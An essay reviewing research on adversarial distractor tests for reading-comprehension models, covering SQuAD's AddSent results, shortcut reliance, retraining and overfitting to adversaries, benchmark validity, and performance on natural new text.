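To say whether reliance on a cue rules out understanding, one needs some account of what understanding is. Ray Choudhury and colleagues think that the word is misleading when applied to current systems, and propose a standard for "human-level competence" at a task instead. A system meets it if it

- performs the task correctly,
- relies mainly on information that a competent human speaker would also find relevant, and
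- does so consistently when the data changes in ways that don't trouble competent speakers.

Right answers aren't sufficient for understanding, because a system can get them from a shallow rule. Using relevant information isn't sufficient either, since the system may have memorised a strategy for a limited set of examples. The criterion doesn't require a system to work the way people do. Experts would accept a prediction of patients' health based on a previously unknown drug interaction once they saw the pattern, but not one based on the release dates of Marvel films.

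The invented matcher uses some relevant information, since a person would also look for the question's words. But it ignores whom the sentence is about, which is just as relevant, and it fails on a distractor that barely affects people. It therefore does not meet the criterion, even on questions it answers correctly.

Ray Choudhury and colleagues applied the criterion to five networks (RoBERTa-large and four sizes of BERT) and two skills. One is coreference, working out which expressions refer to the same thing. For instance, a passage says that Leo Strauss was a philosopher and that "he" was born in Germany, and the question asks where the author of one of Strauss's books was born. The other is comparison, such as working out which of two films came out earlier.

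They fine-tuned each network on about 20,000 questions for each skill, then tested it on altered examples with a different correct answer. The coreference examples were their 100 passages with an added sentence. In one, the composer Górecki says he had an aunt in Auschwitz, but in the edited version a nephew named Mike Wazowski had the aunt instead. To test the comparison skill, they replaced the comparing word with its opposite, first using words common in the training data and then words absent from it, such as "more junior" for "older". The table gives F1 scores.

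| Network | Coreference, original | Coreference, altered | Comparison, original | Comparison, familiar opposite | Comparison, unfamiliar opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 92.0 | 70.7 | 99.4 | 98.9 | 77.2 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 50.8 | 98.9 | 93.1 | 68.7 |
| BERT-base | 82.5 | 39.2 | 98.4 | 91.8 | 58.1 |
| BERT-medium | 74.0 | 35.8 | 97.4 | 96.5 | 64.4 |
| BERT-small | 67.2 | 29.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 57.1 |

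On coreference, every network lost at least 21 points, so none met the consistency requirement. On comparison, the four larger networks did almost as well with familiar opposites as with the original questions. A rule such as "pick the second film" can't produce that result, which suggests that the networks used the comparing word. They did much worse with unfamiliar words. BERT-base was barely above the roughly 50 expected from guessing between two options.

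BERT-small seems to have used a shortcut, picking the earlier date most of the time, whatever the question asked. It got 87% of the original questions exactly right when they contained "earlier", "first" or "older", the most common comparison words in its training data, but only 28% of the others, well below the roughly 50% that guessing would give.

There are reasons to be cautious about the results for unfamiliar words. The published list of replacements includes "less recently" as an opposite of both "earlier" and "first", although it means nearly the same as both. If the answer key was reversed for those questions, the networks lost points for right answers, and some of the drop is spurious. Ray Choudhury and colleagues also report no test of human readers on the altered questions, so it is an assumption that the changes don't trouble people. Phrases such as "more old" might slow some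 readers down.

It was even harder to establish whether the networks relied on relevant information. The researchers used two methods that estimate how much each word contributes to an answer, and checked how often the comparing word stood out. With the first method, integrated gradients, it stood out 34% of the time for RoBERTa-large and 86% for BERT-small. With the second, which hides one word at a time and measures the effect, the figures were 67% and 16%. The two methods rank the networks in opposite order, so at least one of them does not reliably show what the networks do. For now, changing the text and observing the answer gives more reliable evidence of what a model uses.

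### Performance and competence

Some philosophers and psychologists would object that failing even a well-designed test shows only a system's performance, not its competence, meaning its underlying capacity. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) argues that researchers comparing people with machines have neglected this distinction, and calls for "species-fair" comparisons that put similar constraints on both.

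Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence as the capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and a competent student who panics performs badly. Researchers readily accept that a model can score well without competence, but seldom consider that a competent model might score badly.

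In one of their examples, a language model often does worse when researchers ask it which of two sentences is better English than when they compare the probabilities it assigns to "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". The question adds a demand that has nothing to do with knowing grammar. In another example, people beat language models on sentences with deeply nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When the models were given a few examples in their prompts, they did as well as the people or better.

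The 2017 comparison may have been unfair in a similar way, because the models were trained on SQuAD, where the best match is nearly always right. Millière and Rathkopf also describe small networks that learned a general method of arithmetic while a cruder mechanism interfered with it. A reading model could similarly contain both the reader and the matcher, and give the matcher's answer whenever they disagree. They would seldom disagree on ordinary passages, but they would on most passages with a distractor, and the model would then score as badly as the matcher alone. Adversarial accuracy couldn't distinguish this combined model from the matcher alone. A small amount of retraining might, because the combined model would only have to give less weight to matching, whereas the matcher would have to learn to read. It is unclear whether any of the 2017 models worked this way.

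Millière and Rathkopf also warn against treating a method as inferior merely because people don't use it. A network that adds numbers by an unfamiliar but general procedure is competent at addition, but one that looks up memorised sums isn't. Word matching also fails this standard, because it stops working when a similar sentence appears. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes a related argument about BERT, which seems to assume that a text implies any sentence made up of its words. Such rules can't explain success that would persist if the circumstances were different. So the objection to word matching is that it isn't general, and the same objection would apply to a person who read that way.

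### Skimming, and understanding by degrees

People sometimes rely on keywords when they read, too. Ray Choudhury and colleagues note that readers skim to save effort and that superficial cues mislead even capable students. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of "anthropofabulation", the habit of scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. If relying on keywords were incompatible with understanding, much ordinary human reading wouldn't count as understanding either.

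Jia and Liang largely avoided this mistake by testing real crowdworkers, who presumably skimmed as much as anyone does when paid for quick work. The workers lost little accuracy when a random distractor was added, which suggests that people who skim for keywords usually still notice when a sentence is about somebody else, or slow down when two sentences look alike. Both people and the 2017 models therefore use the keyword cue, but it overrides the rest of the text more often in the models.

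Understanding also comes in degrees. A model that answers "Jeff Dean" has at least recognised that the question asks for a quarterback. A model that relies on the cue may therefore understand some of the passage, but it does not reliably grasp the distinction that the distractor tests, such as which person a statement is about.

Under some definitions of understanding, no such test can measure it. Bowman discusses Bender and Koller's argument that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning. He finds it convincing if "meaning" refers to the relation between language and the world outside it. By that definition, a translation program trained only on text would lack access to meaning even if it had built a rich internal model of the world. It would lack that access whether its gap was large or zero, so adversarial accuracy couldn't show whether it understood. The numbered argument makes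 sense only if understanding shows in how a model handles text.

### What a score entitles one to claim

Psychologists have long faced the same problem with tests of personality and intelligence. They use the term construct validity for how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks (standard tests) for language models. Of these, 78% defined the ability they set out to measure, but almost half of the definitions were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that most researchers nevertheless report benchmark results as if they were the capabilities themselves.

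Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why an exam can be valid for people but not for models. They treat a person's interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks each possible example as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f\*, and F<sub>h</sub> is the set of interpretations that people actually have. A "keystone" is a minimal set S of examples such that

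$$\text{if } f \in F_h \text{ and } f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S, \text{ then } f = f^*$$

Anyone who gets the keystone examples right must therefore have the concept right. This works because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, consistent ways. For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. But if models can misunderstand in ways that people don't, a model can get the same examples right and still have the concept wrong.

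Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. But after defining a concept correctly, they failed about 40% of the time when they had to produce or edit an example of it. The framework assumes that people who can define a concept can also use it, which may overestimate people. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the failure rates may not apply to current ones, but the reasoning about exams doesn't depend on those rates.

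It also fits the 2017 results. Someone who can work out from the passage that John Elway was the quarterback aged 38 can normally also tell that a sentence about Jeff Dean and a different game is irrelevant, so the ordinary question is a fair test of both abilities in people. The BiDAF ensemble had only the first ability, and nobody could have known this from its answer to the ordinary question.

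Recent work applies similar caution to failures. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) states that a single test can't prove that a model has or lacks a capacity. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), models struggled with tasks in invented languages despite strong results on established tests of reasoning and language. The paper explains this by arguing that many of those tests don't clearly require the abilities they are meant to measure. It also argues from the same kind of task that models do form abstractions based on meaning, so it treats the disappointing scores as evidence against the established tests more than against the models.

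The gap is strong evidence that the models of 2017 often gave more weight to shared words and the expected type of answer than to mismatched names, dates or other details. Their standard scores therefore overstated how well they could distinguish a sentence that answers a question from one that only resembles an answer. The gap is weaker evidence about understanding in general, which involves many other abilities, few of which are tested by a single kind of alteration.

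The size of the gap also doesn't measure how much the standard score overstates understanding. If the distractors had been a better match than the real evidence in only 30 of the matcher's 80 passages, the gap would have been 30 points instead of 60, but the matcher would not have understood any more than it did.

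## What it means when the gap narrows: retraining and newer models

A model's adversarial accuracy can rise because the model reads more carefully, or because it has learned to recognise the adversary's alterations. Jia and Liang encountered this problem when they tried the obvious remedy of training a model on passages that contain distractors.

### Retraining BiDAF

Jia and Liang trained one BiDAF network on SQuAD's ordinary training examples and another on those examples plus copies with a distractor sentence added to the end of the passage. They used the uncorrected distractors that AddSent's program produces, because paying crowdworkers to edit one for every training example would have cost too much.

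They also wrote AddSentMod, a variant of the adversary that puts the distractor at the beginning of the passage and uses different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean". The table gives F1 scores.

| Test | Ordinary training | Training with distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Retraining shrank the gap on AddSent from 41 points to less than 5, but the gap was still 36 points on AddSentMod, which moves the added sentence and changes the fake answers. Someone who can tell that a sentence about Champ Bowl XXXIV doesn't answer a question about Super Bowl XXXIII can tell this wherever the sentence appears. Jia and Liang concluded that the network had only learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject AddSent's usual fake answers.

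The retrained network can't have learned to ignore the last sentence of every passage, because some ordinary passages have the answer there and its score on unaltered passages hardly fell. It more likely learned something narrower, such as distrusting a last sentence that closely resembles the question. Either way, it had overfitted to the adversary, using peculiarities of AddSent's distractors as a new shortcut.

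### Varying the distractors

AddSentMod changes two things at once, so it can't show which one the network relied on. Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, tested them separately. They used a stronger model related to BiDAF that uses ELMo, pretrained word vectors that depend on the surrounding sentence. The model ranked third among single models on the SQuAD leaderboard in January 2018.

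Their method for generating training data, AddSentDiverse, inserts the distractor at a random place in the passage and draws each fake answer at random from all the SQuAD training answers of the right type, so the network can't learn to recognize distractors by particular names. They compared training on ordinary examples alone with training on data that included 20% AddSent or AddSentDiverse examples.

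| Training data | Unaltered | Distractor last (AddSent) | Distractor first | Distractor anywhere | First, with new fake answers (AddSentMod) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| With AddSent | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

The network trained with AddSent lost about 28 points when the distractor moved from the end to the beginning, and another 5 when the fake answers changed too. It had therefore relied mostly on the distractor's position. When the distractor could be anywhere, 77% of the network's errors were still answers taken from the distractor.

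Networks trained with the distractor always first or always last did well only when the test put it in the same position. Training with it in the middle worked nearly as well as placing it at random, perhaps because the middle falls at a different sentence in each passage, which makes it harder to learn a rule based on position.

Wang and Bansal also added inputs that marked whether each passage word had a synonym or antonym in the question, and vice versa. This raised the score on AddSent from 77.0 to 78.9 and regained the point the network had lost on unaltered passages after retraining. They argue that a network can learn to use these inputs only if its training includes distractors. The AddSent scores don't really support that, because the network trained without distractors also gained about two points.

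Most of the final network's errors on AddSent were ordinary mistakes, since 64% were on questions that it also got wrong without a distractor. A third of its errors were answers taken from the distractor, and some of those distractors did answer the question.

This is much better evidence of improved reading than the retrained BiDAF's 70.4, since neither the distractor's position nor a list of fake names can explain it. However, every distractor in these tests was made by AddSent's method of changing some of the question's words and turning the result into a statement. The network may have learned to reject sentences of that form and might still fail on a distractor written another way.

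### New distractors, and the opposite fault

Changing the number of distractors can also expose overfitting. In *Power in Numbers*, Marcus (2024) used GPT-3.5 to write five distractors for each SQuAD question, then used them to train ELECTRA-Small, a pretrained encoder. With ordinary training, the model scored 83.9 F1 on unaltered passages and 29.3 when one distractor was added at the end of the passage.

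After training on passages with one distractor at the end, ELECTRA-Small scored 84.2 on passages of that kind, slightly above its original score on unaltered passages. It scored 34.4 with two distractors at the end, and 24.1 with one at the beginning, which was worse than without the training.

Training with four or five distractors at the end worked better. The model then scored above 70 on every test except the one with a single distractor at the beginning, where it stayed below 40. Marcus could not explain the exception. The model may have recognised a distractor either by its place at the end or by similar sentences next to it, and a single distractor at the beginning has neither cue.

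Some of these distractors weren't valid. For a question about what committees in the Scottish Parliament are compared to other systems, the distractor was that they are "like elephants in the African savannah", which is absurd but answers the question. Marcus reviewed 100 errors and found that 29 involved distractors that, like this one, kept some of the question's nouns. A model that learns to reject such sentences is learning to spot GPT-3.5's additions rather than to read.

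Retraining can also replace one fault with its opposite. In *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization*, Zhou, Huang and Zhu (2019) tested models on two kinds of altered example. One kind changes the meaning of some text, as AddSent's distractors do, and tests for overstability. The other replaces words with synonyms and tests for oversensitivity. The table shows BERT-base's F1 scores.

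| Training data | Changed meaning | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 48.8 | 73.1 |
| Changed meaning only | 77.8 | 26.4 |
| Synonyms only | 48.8 | 79.9 |
| Ordinary examples and both kinds of alteration | 84.1 | 76.5 |

Training on changed meanings raised the first score by 29 points and lowered the second by 47. The first score alone would suggest that the model had become much better at reading, when it had mostly become more sensitive to any mismatch between question and passage. Training on both kinds avoided this trade-off for BERT-base, but two older networks still scored two or three points lower on synonyms than with ordinary training.

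The drop to 26.4 may exaggerate the effect. The training examples with changed meanings included questions that have no answer, so BERT may have learned to predict "unanswerable" whenever the wording was unfamiliar. A program chose the synonyms, and some of them probably changed the meaning.

### Inoculation

Retraining can also help to diagnose why a model failed in the first place. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed giving an already trained model a small number of altered examples, like a vaccine, and then testing it on both the original and the altered test sets. They distinguish three outcomes:

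- The gap closes and the original score holds. The model was able to handle the alteration, and its training data probably just lacked examples of it.
- Neither score changes much. The model can't adapt even after some exposure, which points to a weakness in the model itself.
- The original score falls, whether or not the altered one rises. The model is adapting to something in the altered examples that conflicts with the original data, such as a quirk that only one of the two sets has.

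All three occurred in tests of whether one statement follows from another. One test added the words "and true is true" to a statement, which doesn't change its meaning. Fine-tuning a network called ESIM on only 100 examples closed over 90% of the gap, so its original failure was weak evidence about its ability to understand language. Fine-tuning hardly helped with misspelled words.

The third outcome occurred on a test of reasoning about numbers. ESIM closed the whole gap after 100 examples, but its score on the original test fell substantially. A network is unlikely to learn arithmetic from 100 examples, and Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules were enough to score over 80% on the test. For instance, 35% of the statements contained "more than" or "less than", and the correct label for 95% of those was "neutral".

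For SQuAD, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BiDAF on 400 of the released AddOneSent examples. This closed more than 60% of the gap, but the score on the original questions fell by 7%. QANet, another network of the period, showed the same trend. The likely explanation is again position, since the distractor always comes last. The original score fell more than in Jia and Liang's experiment, probably because the fine-tuning used only altered examples, so nothing taught the network that a last sentence can contain the answer.

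Inoculation might have revealed whether word matching was overriding an ability to read that BiDAF already had. If so, a few examples should have closed the gap without lowering the original score. The result doesn't show this, but it doesn't rule it out either, because learning to ignore the last sentence was an easier way to reduce the errors. A fairer test would vary the distractor's position and mix in ordinary examples. Wang and Bansal's training data did both, though it was much larger, and their network adapted with little loss of accuracy. This agrees with Lai and colleagues' evidence that much of the weakness came from the training data.

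### Models that never trained on the adversary

If a model does better on AddSent without training on distractors, overfitting to the adversary is less likely to explain the gain. Bowman collected such scores up to 2019, including one for XLNet, a pretrained encoder that followed BERT. *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported scores for DeBERTa-large. The last column of the table is an estimate, explained below, of the average F1 on only the passages with an added sentence.

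| Reader | Year | Unaltered | AddSent | AddOneSent | Altered passages only (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet ensemble | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 | 41 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 | 54 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 | 61 |
| DeBERTa-large | reported 2023 | – | 86.5 | 89.1 | 84 |
| Human readers | 2017 | 92.6 | 79.5 | 89.2 | 88 |

Published scores from BERT onwards are probably not comparable with those of 2017. Jia and Liang counted each question once, but the released files (3,560 items for AddSent and 1,787 for AddOneSent) list every altered version separately, apparently alongside the 1,000 originals. Averaging over a file therefore gives unaltered passages 28% of the weight for AddSent and 56% for AddOneSent, and never selects the worst version of a question. At least one recent paper, *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh, 2026),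 seems to average this way, since it breaks down a model's AddSent results over 3,560 items.

The later scores in the table fit this explanation. Let x be XLNet-Base's average score on altered passages. If both of its scores are plain averages over the files, then

$$0.28 \times 89 + 0.72\,x = 69 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.56 \times 89 + 0.44\,x = 77$$

The first equation gives x ≈ 61 and the second gives x ≈ 62. If the AddSent score had used the worst version of each question, the first result should have been clearly lower. For BERT-Base, the same calculation gives 55 and 53. For DeBERTa-large, whose score on unaltered passages is missing, solving both equations gives about 93 on unaltered passages and 84 on altered ones.

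The progress is real even after this correction. The estimated score on altered passages rose from 41 to 84, and training on AddSent's distractors can't explain the gain. But the published figures make the progress look larger and earlier than it was. On altered passages, the error rate fell by about a third through 2019, from 59% to 39%, whereas Bowman concluded from the published figures that error rates had been cut in half. DeBERTa-large was probably about four points behind humans on altered passages, although its published score of 89.1 nearly matches the human 89.2.

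The comparison mixes models of different sizes, and size seems to matter. In *Look Within or Look Beyond?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) reported AddSent scores of 71.1 for RoBERTa-base and 77.7 for the larger RoBERTa-large. But newer or larger models did not always score higher. They reported 63.7 for OPT-13B, a language model with 13 billion parameters, after fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples. OPT-13B and RoBERTa-large each lost about 15 points compared with unaltered passages. Wang and Bansal's network had a higher standard score than the ReasoNet ensemble but scored only 42.5 on AddSent before they retrained it.

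Wu and colleagues also raised the score without using distractors in training. During further pretraining, they slightly shifted the numbers that represent each word in whatever direction most disrupted the model's predictions, and trained it to predict well despite the shift. This raised BERT-base's score on AddSent from 65.7 to 69.5. The gain is small, but it can't have come from learning the position or names of AddSent's distractors.

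### Current language models and a public test set

There seem to be no published AddSent or AddOneSent scores for GPT-4 or the leading language models of 2025 and 2026. The nearest results come from related tests. *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 with 66 kinds of alteration on 21 datasets, including SQuAD. *Robustness Over Time* (2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o on *Adversarial GLUE*. Some examples in that benchmark are adapted from Jia and Liang's data, but the paper gives results by task and not for those examples separately.

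A high score for a current model would also be hard to interpret, because the altered passages and their answers have been public since 2017. The model's training text may include them, along with the many papers that reprint the Jeff Dean example. The model could then score well because it had memorized the correct answers or learned that "Jeff Dean" is never one of them.

Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh's retraining experiment shows a more direct form of the problem. They trained ELECTRA-base, a larger version of Marcus's model, on ordinary SQuAD examples and 1,779 AddSent examples. Its exact-match score on AddSent rose from 68.9% to 88.4%, and its score on SQuAD's development set rose from 85.5% to 90.0%. They attribute both gains to the larger model's capacity, because the same training had made ELECTRA-Small much worse on ordinary questions.

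Leakage between training and test data is another possible explanation. The 1,779 training examples are half of the released AddSent file, which contains several versions of most questions. If the split put versions of the same question on both sides, the model trained on some of the questions and answers that later appeared in its test. One account of the training data also lists 10,570 ordinary SQuAD examples, the same number as in the development set. If those were the development questions, both final scores partly measure memory. Testing on AddSentMod or another new adversary would have helped distinguish overfitting from better reading, but the paper leaves other adversarial test sets to future work.

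### Bowman on underclaiming

Bowman points to the opposite mistake, which he calls underclaiming, where researchers describe systems as less capable than they are. His first example is Jia and Liang's result. It concerned networks that had learned the task from SQuAD alone, but later papers often cite it as a fact about neural networks in general. An award-winning 2020 paper, for instance, cited it to support the claim that the behaviour of "current deep learning systems" on unfamiliar data is "unpredictable and inconsistent with that of humans". By then, BERT and XLNet were already doing much better on the same test.

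Published analyses lag behind new models, partly because analysis takes time. Bowman looked at ten randomly chosen papers on pretrained models from a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT. Readers therefore compare the successes of new systems with the failures of old ones. The difference in performance can be large. On one small test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96%.

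Bowman thinks underclaiming does practical harm. A company that can see its system working has little reason to listen to researchers who say the system understands nothing, even when they are right that it is biased. Underestimating current systems also makes it harder to prepare for more capable ones. He proposes that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test's designers set out to trick that model or a similar one.

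The 2017 average of 36.4 under AddSent describes sixteen models of that year, so it is fair to criticize people who cite it as evidence about later ones. The newer scores show that this one adversary now causes far fewer errors, but they don't establish that the weakness is gone. A score under one adversary is only an upper bound on a model's worst-case score. A score of 39 therefore showed that the worst case was poor, but a score of 86.5 is consistent with almost any worst case below it.

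Later models were vulnerable to other adversaries. RoBERTa-large lost 21 points when Ray Choudhury and colleagues added sentences that changed the correct answer, and GPT-4 lost 14 F1 points when *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) added four plausible but misleading paragraphs. These results are a reason to test a new model with something other than AddSent before concluding that distractors no longer mislead it, but they don't justify citing the 2017 scores as current.

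### Reporting several adversaries

Using several adversaries gives a tighter bound. If a model has adversarial accuracies Adv₁ to Adv<sub>K</sub> on the same questions, and all K adversaries return only valid, permitted alterations, then

$$\mathrm{Worst}(f) \le \min\big(\mathrm{Adv}_1(f), \ldots, \mathrm{Adv}_K(f)\big)$$

AddSent and AddSentMod together give a bound of 34.3 for BiDAF with ordinary training and 39.2 for the retrained network. Retraining therefore raised the bound by only about 5 points, although the AddSent score alone rose by 36. The separate scores are also worth reporting because they show which alterations the model can't handle.

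A useful set of adversaries would vary the position, number and style of the distractors. Ten variants of AddSent that all put the distractor last would have missed what the retrained BiDAF had learned. The set would also include rewordings, along with edits that change the answer, because Zhou and colleagues found that fixing one fault can worsen another.

At least one adversary should also be newer than the model. Then nobody can have trained the model on the adversary's examples, even by accident, or designed it with that test in mind. But the designers of a new adversary may keep trying until they find something the model gets wrong. They can limit this risk by settling on the method before running it on the model, as Jia and Liang did for twelve of their sixteen models, and by giving the same altered passages to human readers.

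## Whether the score predicts performance on ordinary new text

People who only want answers from ordinary text could object that adversarial accuracy measures a problem they will never have, because hardly anyone would end an encyclopedia paragraph on Super Bowl 50 with a sentence about Jeff Dean and Champ Bowl XXXIV.

How serious this objection is depends on how often something like a distractor turns up. Suppose a share r of passages contain one, and a model's accuracy is Adv on those passages and Acc on the rest. Its overall accuracy is then

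$$(1 - r)\,\mathrm{Acc} + r\,\mathrm{Adv}$$

The sixteen models tested in 2017 averaged 75.4 F1 on unaltered passages and 46.6 under AddOneSent, which adds one randomly chosen distractor sentence. The average would fall by 0.3 points if 1% of passages contained such a sentence, and by almost 9 points if 30% did.

Adversarial accuracy could still be useful when distractors are rare, if models that resist them also perform better on unfamiliar text in general. Testing this requires new text that nobody wrote to mislead a model.

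### New questions from four sources

Miller and colleagues found that scores hardly changed on new Wikipedia articles. They built three more test sets in the same way from *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They matched SQuAD's passage lengths and gave crowdworkers nearly the same instructions, software and pay as SQuAD's makers had. Each of the four sets, including the Wikipedia one, has between about 7,900 and 10,100 questions. Because little besides the source of the text differs, a drop in score is probably due to the text.

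The researchers ran more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard on these sets, as submitted. For comparison, members of the team answered about 1,000 questions from each set after practising on 500 others. They scored 95.1 F1 on SQuAD, better than the crowdworkers' 91.2. The table shows how many F1 points each group lost compared with SQuAD.

| Source of the new passages | Models, average | BERT-large | Human readers |
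|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| *New York Times* | 3.8 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 11.5 | 2.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 11.9 | 3.0 |

The models had trouble with ordinary text, at least when it was informal. No adversary was involved, and people read the same reviews almost as well as they read Wikipedia.

It isn't clear why scores fell on the new test sets. Miller and colleagues checked whether these sets had different types of answers, more complicated sentences or questions that needed more reasoning, but none of these explained much of the drop. On Reddit, for instance, the different mix of answer types would account for only two or three of the 14 points lost. The models may have learned shortcuts that work less well on informal writing, but we can't tell from the scores alone.

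### Adaptive overfitting

The new Wikipedia questions check for a separate possible problem with the standard score. Researchers have tested models on the same SQuAD questions for years, so some models may have scored well only because they happened to suit those questions. This is called adaptive overfitting, and it would make the published scores too high even for Wikipedia.

Miller and colleagues split the difference between a model's errors on the old and new test sets into three parts:

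$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

L is the model's average error, S is the old test set, and D is its source, meaning all the questions that could have been collected in the same way. S′ and D′ are the new test set and its source. The first bracket is the effect of adaptive overfitting, the second is the effect of changing the source, and the third is the effect of chance in which new questions were collected. The third is small, since the margin of error on the new Wikipedia set averages 0.6 F1 points. If the new source is also Wikipedia, the second should be small too, so a large difference in error between the two test sets would point to overfitting.

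Scores on the SQuAD test set and on the new questions rose together in an almost perfectly straight line. Each extra point on SQuAD came with about 0.92 points on the new questions. Later models had benefited from more feedback from the test set, and if this had led to overfitting, their scores would have levelled off on the new questions while still rising on SQuAD.

The figure of 0.92 is less than 1, and the best models lost two or three points while some of the weakest lost nothing. These losses may not be a sign of overfitting to the old test set, because human readers, who can't have overfitted to it, also lost 2.7 points, exactly as many as XLNet, the top model. The new questions are probably a little harder or less carefully written. When the researchers removed malformed questions and answers by hand, the models gained almost a point on average.

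The same kind of comparison can detect cheating. Miller and colleagues also compared models' scores on SQuAD's public development questions with their scores on its private test questions. Three models did suspiciously well on the development questions, and all three had been trained on them.

Image classification shows a similar pattern. When researchers collected new images for two standard tests, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, accuracy fell, but improvements on the old images largely carried over to the new ones (*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, 2026). *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) puts the drops at 3–15% for CIFAR-10 and 11–14% for ImageNet, and attributes them mostly to differences between the old and new images. These findings apply to ordinary research. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) reports that deliberate attacks using leaderboard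 feedback produced misleading scores on benchmarks for language models.

SQuAD scores accurately measured performance on SQuAD, and they mislead only someone who assumes they also apply to other text, such as Amazon reviews or passages with distractors.

### Do the two kinds of robustness go together?

Miller and colleagues also tested their models on AddSent and AddOneSent, and checked how well a straight line based on SQuAD scores predicted the results on each. They measured this with R², the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for.

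| Test | R² |
|---|---|
| New Wikipedia | 0.99 |
| *New York Times* | 0.97 |
| Reddit | 0.90 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.89 |
| AddOneSent | 0.79 |
| AddSent | 0.73 |

Models with higher SQuAD scores usually did better on both Amazon reviews and AddSent. But the SQuAD score predicted adversarial accuracy less well than it predicted accuracy on any of the natural sources. AddSent's scores are noisier because it uses only 1,000 questions, though the resulting error of a point or two is small compared with the differences between models.

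Adversarial accuracy thus contains some information about a model that its SQuAD score doesn't. But it can't much improve a forecast of how these models would do on Amazon reviews, because their SQuAD scores leave only 11% of the variation unexplained.

ReasoNet and the Mnemonic Reader, two ensembles from 2017, scored 82.6 and 82.4 on the SQuAD test set. Jia and Liang found that the Mnemonic Reader was clearly better at resisting distractors, scoring 46.2 under AddSent against ReasoNet's 39.4. On *New York Times* articles, both scored 78.5. The Mnemonic Reader's advantage evidently didn't carry over to newspapers, though one pair of models is weak evidence, especially on the easiest of the three unfamiliar sources.

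The SQuAD score is less reliable for choosing between the best models, whose scores are close together. XLNet ranked first on SQuAD but 34th on *New York Times* text, where it lost almost 11 points. A variant called XLNet-123 lost only about two.

### Sixteen datasets

Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) made a larger comparison in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, testing over 350 models, with 11 million to 175 billion parameters, on SQuAD and 15 other datasets. These included Miller and colleagues' four sets and questions about film plots, school textbooks and medical articles.

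A model's SQuAD score largely predicted how well it did on other datasets. Among models fine-tuned on SQuAD in the usual way, the network's design and size made little difference once the SQuAD score was taken into account. Awadalla and colleagues define a model's "effective robustness" as the amount by which its score on the other datasets exceeds what the trend for fine-tuned models would predict from its SQuAD score.

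The main exceptions were language models that had not been fine-tuned on SQuAD. Some received only the passage and question, and others also received a few worked examples in the prompt. Both groups were well above the trend. The best fine-tuned model beat the best model with prompt examples by more than 10 points on SQuAD, but the two did about equally well on the other datasets.

Fine-tuning also seemed to reduce this advantage. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-type models on 1,024 SQuAD examples instead of 16, the models got better at SQuAD but their effective robustness fell. This fits the research on shortcuts, which suggests that training on SQuAD teaches habits that work mainly on SQuAD, although Awadalla and colleagues didn't identify any particular habit.

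The experiments covered only natural differences between datasets, so they can't show whether adversarial accuracy rises and falls with accuracy on new text. The closest test was of two training methods, RXF and FreeLB, which use adversarial training to make models more robust. Neither noticeably improved effective robustness. Training against artificial disturbances therefore doesn't automatically help with natural ones, but a method that teaches models to reject distractors might have a different effect.

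### Edits by Wikipedia's contributors

Wikipedia's revision history contains many slightly different versions of the same passages. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Beyond Static Synthetic Noise*, used these as a natural counterpart to Jia and Liang's alterations. They found SQuAD passages in the revision history and replaced each with the version from the next edit. They kept a question only if its accepted answers still appeared in the new version. When a passage had several edited versions, they chose one at random.

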